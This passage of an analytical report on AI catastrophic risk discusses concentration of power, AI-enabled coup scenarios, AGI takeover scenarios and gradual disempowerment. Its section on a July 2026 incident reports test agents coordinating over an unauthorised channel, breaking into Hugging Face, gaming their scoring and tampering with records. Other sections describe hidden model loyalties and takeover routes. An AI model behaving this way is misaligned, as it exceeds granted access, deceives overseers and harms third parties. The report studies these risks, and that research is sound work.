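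Developers can narrow access further by choosing who may use their models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and said it did not intend to release it generally. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, selected organisations could use it through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* confuses this model with Fable 5, but it names eleven launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

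There is a good case for restricting the release of a model that can find flaws in widely used software, because people can use it to exploit those flaws as well as repair them. If Microsoft, one of the partners, gets the model before criminals do, it can protect millions of people. But restricted release puts those outside the group at a disadvantage. A hospital in Nairobi has to wait for a foreign company to fix its software, and a small security firm has to compete with weaker tools against CrowdStrike, another partner.

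About two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, so the partners had exclusive access to this general level of ability only briefly. The restrictions on cybersecurity lasted longer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and limited its distribution. Anthropic can therefore decide how much of the model's ability each customer may use.

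### From market power to political power

Carvalho thinks that fear of rogue superintelligence has distracted people from the older problem of who controls the people who control AI. He examines what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AGI arrives and a small elite comes to dominate everyone else.

Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their secrets. With cheaper capital and lighter regulation, the companies buy up their suppliers and the businesses that use their models. They can also exploit customers who have committed to AI. For example, once an accountancy firm has dismissed most of its staff and reorganised around one model, the developer can raise the model's price until it captures most of the firm's profit. Carvalho calls the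 result an "AI black hole" because it absorbs a growing share of the world economy.

Economic control then becomes political. A company that supplies much of a country's thinking work could withdraw it, which would act like a national strike. It could also quietly give a critic a worse version of the model, and the critic might never be able to prove it.

The second part does not depend on monopoly. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries largely because they needed workers and feared unrest. Factory owners wanted healthy, literate employees, and strikes cost them money. If AI and robots did all the work, the rich would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income. They might also leave the market. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, and use them to grow its food and run its household.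 The family would no longer sell cars or pay wages, so the state would have almost nothing to tax.

Carvalho doesn't claim that this long chain of events is likely. There is some evidence for the early steps, such as the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture, which its backers announced at the White House in January 2025, but nobody has observed the later ones. The events of June 2026 also fit his account imperfectly. He expects the leading American companies to merge gradually with the state, but the government, which clearly had more power at that point, withdrew one company's best models with a single letter, and the company objected publicly.

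Governments funded largely by oil offer a partial test of the second part, because they can pay their bills without taxing many workers. Several Gulf monarchies have stayed autocratic on oil money, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's labour. But Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and engineers, so we can't infer from its case what would happen if a state needed none of them.

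### Coups without soldiers

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs other people's help. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the protection this need for help provides in three ways.

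- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders first. Nobody refuses to fire, leaks the plan to a newspaper or goes on strike.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company orders the systems that do its research to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. That generation does the same to its successors, until compromised systems control weapons. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.
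- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best AI to themselves and use vast numbers of copies to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the conspirators might not need to control the whole army.

All three require AI far beyond today's. Forethought assumes systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The first two also require governments and armies to hand important work to such systems. Armies would presumably test them first. Forethought agrees that armies would be cautious but thinks fear of a rival could lead them to rush.

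The best counterargument is that AI could also make coups harder. Developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought recommends rules of this kind. Threats against family, which can coerce a soldier, would not work on a machine. But someone has to decide what the machine does when the head of state's orders conflict with the law, and the head of state will influence that decision.

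Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that developers share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Restricted release can work against this sharing. It keeps dangerous tools away from criminals but leaves those tools with a smaller group, who might also misuse them.

A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that the conspirators would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

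### One concern, two framings

Reports that otherwise have little in common discuss concentration in AI. The Financial Stability Board treats it as a problem of outages, prices and contracts, and its analysis would hold even if AI never improved again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it could become an autonomous power. It lists concentration of power as a main risk only under the third view, alongside loss of control.

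*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one that involves no AGI but is much worse than high prices. In this scenario, called "Big AI", systems remain imperfect and need human oversight. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves towards restricting open models, and a few companies become the gateway to everyday life. In one of the scenario's two endings, even governments can't challenge these companies.

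The two framings differ mainly in whether people could reverse the harm. Competition authorities have broken up monopolies, and voters have removed governments that protected them. A ruler with an obedient AI army would not have to fear either, and Forethought thinks such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely. Such permanent domination would count as existential on the broader definitions in section 1, even if nobody died. Section 7 considers whether smaller harms could add up to something comparable.

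### Is the concentration likely to last?

The market for models has been more competitive than one might expect from these arguments. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Google and Anthropic have both overtaken it at times since. The price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model in 2024 for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent on comparable ones, according to Carvalho. He is somewhat suspicious of the figure, but still thinks DeepSeek's releases made a future without monopoly markedly more likely.

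DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a bank can download a model and run it on its own computers. Neither the developer nor a government can then switch it off remotely. In July 2025, the Financial Stability Board counted six models with open-source licences among the top 25 on a popular ranking of chatbots. The Board also saw early, modest signs of competition in chips from AMD and Huawei. (Section 10 discusses how far open models lag behind closed ones and whether developers should release them.)

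This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly in models, but weaker evidence that supply is secure. Even if the leading company changes, customers still depend on three or four companies, most of which rely on the same factories in Taiwan. Open models need chips too. Cheap models may also shift profits to other kinds of companies. Carvalho recalls that in the 1990s investors expected companies such as Cisco, which supplied the internet's equipment, to make the largest fortunes, but Google, Facebook and Amazon made them by building services on the internet.

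The changes of leader since 2023 are also an uncertain guide to competition after AGI. Today a developer that falls six months behind can hire its rival's researchers and catch up. Forethought expects that once AI outperforms people at AI research, the leading company's systems would improve themselves and widen its lead. Rivals could still keep up if progress depends more on chips and slow experiments than on clever researchers.

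Even lasting competition between suppliers would not prevent every abuse of power. If AGI were cheap and anyone could buy it, no company could extort a country by refusing to supply it. But a president could still replace disobedient officials with AI systems that obeyed him, as long as one supplier was willing to sell them.

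## What do AGI-centred scenarios claim, and how much of it has been observed?

The coup scenarios in section 5 assume that AI will outperform people at research, planning and hacking. Most accounts in which AI itself takes power make the same assumption and usually have five steps. AI speeds up AI research. It then becomes more capable than people, first at research and later at almost everything. Its goals turn out to differ from those its developers intended. It gains control of important systems, such as laboratories, weapons and power grids, often because people give it access. When it acts against people's interests, they can't regain control.

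### AI 2027

The best-known AGI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional American company whose AI agents do AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next. By late 2027 the company has a system that is better than any human researcher but doesn't share the company's goals. Staff find signs that its goals differ, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival close behind. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, people hand the systems more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the systems kill almost everyone. In the other ending the company goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, but a very small group holds enormous power.

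Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. The story's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

Detail quickly lowers a scenario's probability. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>). At 50% each, it would have a 3% chance. *AI 2027* adds dates, a rival and a committee vote to these steps, so a reader could think an AI takeover quite likely and still think this story very unlikely. But scenarios can also have too little detail. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that writers on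 AI catastrophe seldom explain, step by step, how today's systems would come to threaten humanity, and without such steps nobody can check how far along we are.

| Step | How much of it people have observed by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Observed, especially in coding; a self-sustaining acceleration is still conjectural |
| AI becomes more capable than people | Partly observed, in particular tasks |
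| Its goals differ from those intended | Partly observed: agents have broken rules to get a better score, but a lasting aim to take power is conjectural |
| It gains access to important systems | Partly observed: agents have broken into outside organisations |
| People can't regain control | Conjectural |

### Longer tasks and faster research

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full period since 2019. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,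 with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

The latest values are the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are also mostly software problems that a computer can mark, while the work in many jobs can't be marked this way. A 50% success rate would also be too low to be useful in a control room. The trend is good evidence that AI can do longer technical tasks, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do everything.

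Anthropic has published figures on AI's role in its own research. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised this work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

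Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). More lines of code needn't mean proportionately more progress either, since a team can merge a lot of code that doesn't improve any model.

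### When would AI research feed itself?

Faster research could lead to better AI, which would make research faster still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would be strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much better algorithms get when research effort grows
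- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much more capable models become when algorithms get better

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers need only a third of the computing power to reach the same capability. For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort again, which requires an increase of about 15% per point, continuously compounded. Claude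 Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, and the estimate is that fourfold gain compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, so the true figure is probably lower. They conclude that the loop isn't sustaining itself yet but is getting stronger.

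This conclusion is fragile because the inputs are very uncertain. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But if AI only doubled productivity, the highest figure in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

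Several things could slow the loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some better algorithms only help when developers also train larger models. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses chips at half their potential efficiency can improve only twofold, so progress may come in spurts. Politics could also slow the loop, as local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. However, better models earn money that companies can spend on more chips, and the 15% threshold leaves out this second loop.

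Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that faster AI research would quickly make AI better at everything. Progress is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. Recent models beat people at some optimisation problems even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models often fail at complex debugging. AI could therefore improve rapidly in a few fields while remaining mediocre at other work, such as running a school. The scenario's second step requires progress to spread beyond those few fields, and nobody knows how readily it would.

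AI can be dangerous even if it outperforms people at only a few tasks. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, considers the best models of mid-2026 far better than people at sustained cyberattacks and at finding software flaws.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but many communicated through an unauthorised message board and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), independent investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

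Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents discovered a general way to cheat. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done.

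This is some of the best evidence so far that an AI system's goals can differ from those its developer intended. OpenAI wanted to measure an ability, while the agents pursued the score and also obtained access that nobody had given them. But these findings show no sign of a plan to gain power over people for its own sake.

People regained control, but not quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI could then contain the agents because they weren't trying to survive or hide from it indefinitely, whereas a system with those aims could have used the delay to pursue them.

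Six days is also a short time to study so much material. MINT Research reports that the review covered 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which the investigators read with the help of other AI agents. Those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. Important findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data. *AI #185*, an instalment of a weekly commentary, mentions an earlier incident that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose and that significantly changes the timeline.

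METR wants investigators to go further in future cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would show whether developers can remove the behaviour through training. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

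### Was it an engineering failure?

Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two very different interpretations of the July attack. One camp sees the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions and self-sacrifice, while the other sees badly isolated software with excessive privileges. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, is close to the second camp. It attributes the year's incidents more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new abilities, and argues that companies can fix these flaws with known security practices, such as better isolation and continuous monitoring.

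The editorial is probably right that the immediate remedy is better isolation, which would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever their goals. But poor isolation explains only how they got out, not why hundreds of them used the opportunity to attack another company. Ordinary software doesn't look for a way round its limits. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears that it may be the last.

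Security work also gets harder as the AI systems being contained get better at finding flaws, since a single gap can be enough for them to get out. The *Harvard Gazette* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. If this is correct, known security practices were either inadequate or not in use at four of the richest companies in the world. A failure to use them would be much easier to fix.

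### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

An agent that cheats on a test is a long way from one that would overthrow humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for takeover doesn't cover this distance. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all find it useful. Thorstad separates three claims:

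1. Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument depends on the third claim, but its supporters often argue mainly for the first. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would go as far as the third claim requires only if it cared very little about what happened to people, or cared so much about something else that their fate hardly mattered.

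Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals nobody wanted. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were very simple systems, and Thorstad points out that language models understand much more about what people value. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons.

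However, a model that can give the right answer won't necessarily act on it. OpenAI's agents were much more capable than GPT-4o and could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong, yet hundreds of them took part in the break-in. Thorstad could answer that they were pursuing a better score and not control of the world, and the evidence supports him on that. But the incident weakens his use of a chatbot's answers as evidence about how an agent will behave after days of working towards a goal.

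The takeover argument may also work with a weaker claim than the third. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. If developers run millions of copies of many models, a rare failure could be enough unless other systems or people stopped it. Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has established the third claim, but this doesn't show that a takeover is very unlikely.

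### When people supply the goal

In the misuse variant, which doesn't require AGI, a person wants to do harm and AI provides the skill, so it hardly matters whether AI would develop dangerous goals.

Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center have written a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to work out how it might happen. They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects such an attack eventually and thinks the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because less research is public and no major incident has occurred.

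His threshold is far below those in most AGI-centred scenarios. Chin, for example, illustrates catastrophe with several million deaths. A forecast of an attack that kills 60 people is weak evidence for an attack that kills millions, because larger attacks need more materials, people and luck, and AI may help much less with these than with technical knowledge.

### Access and loss of control

An AI system can cause lasting damage only if it has some way to affect the world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, suggest looking at where people use a system, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to increase all of these. For example, a company whose rival lets AI approve payments without a human check will be tempted to do the same. In their account, society becomes vulnerable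 once advanced systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control.

At that point, the trigger could be an ordinary malfunction rather than a hostile goal, just as a simple bug in a trading program can lose a fortune in minutes. Solving the problem of AI goals would therefore remove only part of the danger, and limits on access would help against both causes.

Stix and colleagues also found that people use "loss of control" for very different things. Some writers require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. To sort this out, Stix and colleagues compared twelve published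 scenarios by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

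The July attack looks like a deviation. It was serious for the companies involved, but it ended within days and has no reported effects on a national scale. Nobody has observed strict loss of control, for the obvious reason that nobody would be left to report it, so assessors will always have to judge it from smaller events and from argument. (Section 7 considers how people might lose influence gradually, without any decisive event.)

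### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, appeared two weeks after *AI 2027* and is the most influential alternative to it. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Companies first have to turn a capable model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change around it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that each stage has its own speed limit, which a more capable model can't remove. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, though its drawbacks are well known.

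There is evidence that people's use of AI lags far behind their access to it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The effects on firms also appear slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

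Slow diffusion is a strong objection to the idea that AGI would transform the economy within months, but a weaker one to the first step of the scenario. A developer can use its own model the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals, courts or air traffic controllers to adopt it. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in six months was also diffusion, but within a single company.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. In July the harm came from a developer's internal test, before any customer was involved. They could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a form of deployment and that the right limits are external, such as better security. But then deployment would also happen inside laboratories, and a regulator that monitored only products would miss it there.

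Their economic and safety arguments are largely independent, as they acknowledge. On safety, they claim that people can keep AI under control without perfecting its goals, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. The events of 2026 are stronger evidence against this claim than against the claim that AI will diffuse slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself, and they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. Their 2025 claim is harder to maintain now that Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback getting stronger, though it remains below their threshold. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

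In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026, which offers a small test of both views. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects mostly failed, as he has admitted. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it is a reason to give his views more weight on how fast models will improve than on what governments and armies will do with them.

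### How definitions change the date of AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. The forecasting website Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey that used a much more demanding definition.

| Forecast in 2026 | What would have to exist | Median date |
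|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a short list of tests, including school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests, including a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
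| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates are the clearest evidence that the definition of AGI affects the forecast. They are four years apart, although similar numbers of people from one community answered both questions. The gap between Metaculus and the institute is much larger, but it is also partly due to different people answering. The word "every" in the institute's definition probably adds many years. Under that definition, AI that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not count as AGI if it was only as good as the average psychotherapist.

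The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts consider 80% likely. Since 2050 is their median date under that assumption, their forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Only the earliest of these dates, August 2028, falls within the five years in which the Turing Institute sees a "realistic possibility" of superintelligence. The forecasts are compatible, however, because an event can be a realistic possibility well before its median forecast date.

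### Why AGI is a poor trigger for policy

If a government applied its strictest rules only once a company had built AGI, the company would have a reason to choose a definition of AGI that its model didn't meet. Even an honest regulator might not recognise when AGI had been built, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people could identify that moment even afterwards.

The greater problem is that the danger may come before AGI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research a little like an epidemic, with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that build on it. A developer could pass 1 at any level of capability, and before anyone noticed progress speeding up. Rapid progress can also happen below 1, for example because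 a company has bought more chips. A rule that took effect only once AGI existed could therefore miss the point at which slowing down was easiest. It also would not have applied to the July attack, which involved no system that met the institute's definition.

Supporters of a threshold reasonably answer that some harms might be irreversible, so the law has to prohibit certain systems before anyone builds them. *AI #185* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Such a ban doesn't wait for superintelligence to appear, but officials would still need something to measure to know when a company was getting too close. Laws against present harms don't have this difficulty. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost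 jobs or damage to the environment.

Legislators could set triggers based on particular abilities, agents' access, or the share of AI research that AI does. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would be better evidence about the feedback loop than an announcement that AGI had arrived. But the companies hold nearly all the data, and once a figure triggered costly rules, they would have a reason to keep it low.

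## Can gradual harms become a catastrophe without AGI?

The takeover scenarios in section 6 depend on a decisive step after which people can't regain control. Some researchers think ordinary harms could accumulate and do comparable damage. If they are right, an assessor who studies lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation is already studying one route to catastrophe.

Geoffrey Hinton kept the two subjects apart in a 2023 interview with CNN, when he described his concerns as different from Timnit Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this remark as an example of a separation she rejects. She distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

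- **Decisive.** AI, usually superintelligence, causes an abrupt and enormous event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
- **Accumulative.** Smaller disruptions build up and interact over the years, until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The harm from climate change accumulates gradually, since no single tonne of carbon dioxide does noticeable damage. Toby Ord's definition excludes catastrophes that build up this way, because he reserves "existential catastrophe" for "a single decisive event".

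Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts, governments watch nearly everyone, and hackers can turn household devices against power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Without the earlier harms, society might have repaired the grid and recovered from the same blackout.

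Nobody in this scenario plans the collapse. Chin notes that writers often call a risk "structural" when it arises mainly from feedback loops, cascades and other complex interactions. The shortage of experienced lawyers mentioned in section 3 would be one example. Each firm would have sensibly decided to train fewer juniors, so a regulator looking for a faulty product or a guilty company would find neither.

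### How harms make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the argument into three claims: (1) AI will cause several distinct harms, (2) their interaction will make the total harm much greater than the sum of the separate harms, and (3) the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

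Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cost £10 billion and a pandemic £50 billion. If they happened ten years apart, they would cost £60 billion in total. If the attack wiped out patient records in the worst week of the pandemic, they might cost £100 billion, with the extra £40 billion coming from the interaction between the two.

Bales concentrates on harms that reduce society's ability to deal with other harms. He describes four ways this could happen:

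- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest. More people compete to join the elite, and those who fail try to overthrow it with the support of people who feel left behind.
- Frequent emergencies exhaust institutions and the public.
- Rich people can buy protection, such as private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

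He then suggests three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control. Competing companies and governments could hand most decisions to AI systems, which pursue measurable targets such as economic growth in ways that harm people's wellbeing. Or AI could take over, which would be easier if people had already given it a lot of power and couldn't agree on how to respond. People who mainly fear a takeover therefore have a reason to care about disinformation and inequality too.

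Bales argues only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He largely sets aside the benefits of AI and the interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that could lead to strict regulation and so prevent other accidents. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it doesn't establish how likely a polycrisis is.

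### What if institutions no longer need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a decline that might not involve a crisis. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

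In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. If AI can do most work more cheaply than people, firms that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. Less of the economy's income then reaches households, and businesses have less reason to make what households want.

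States need people to serve as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Section 5 described how a would-be dictator could exploit AI replacing people in these roles, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to reproduce a cultural pattern. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, although no person set out to preserve Sydney. The harm has been small, but even models from other companies now adopt the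 same personality after a few lines of prompting.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

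Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies could also spend their profits on influencing governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

All three accounts depend on AI much more capable than the systems of October 2026, though none requires a single superintelligence that plots against humanity.

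Kasirzadeh's scenario requires many AI systems that together replace nearly 40% of jobs. AI also handles its own maintenance and improvement, so few of the promised new jobs appear. These systems might fall short of AGI, since most of the old jobs remain. But the scenario is far from the employment records in section 4, which show no mass displacement.

Bales begins with modest assumptions: no one dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has insatiable aims, though he does assume that AI will match or exceed people at many tasks. He allows himself to drop the modest assumptions when he describes how the crisis could end, and his endings include autonomous armies and AI systems that make most of society's decisions.

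Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the most capable AI of the three. The AI must be able to outcompete people in almost every role, including management, art and companionship, so it would count as AGI on the definition in section 1. In their account, people lose influence gradually rather than in a sudden takeover, but the AI that finally displaces them is still AGI.

### From lost jobs to a failed emergency response

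Present harms might lead to a catastrophe through a chain of events. AI reduces employment, so the government collects less tax and cuts services, and people lose trust in it. When a pandemic or a large cyberattack comes, the government has too little money and too few people follow its advice. The evidence is much stronger for some links in this chain than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
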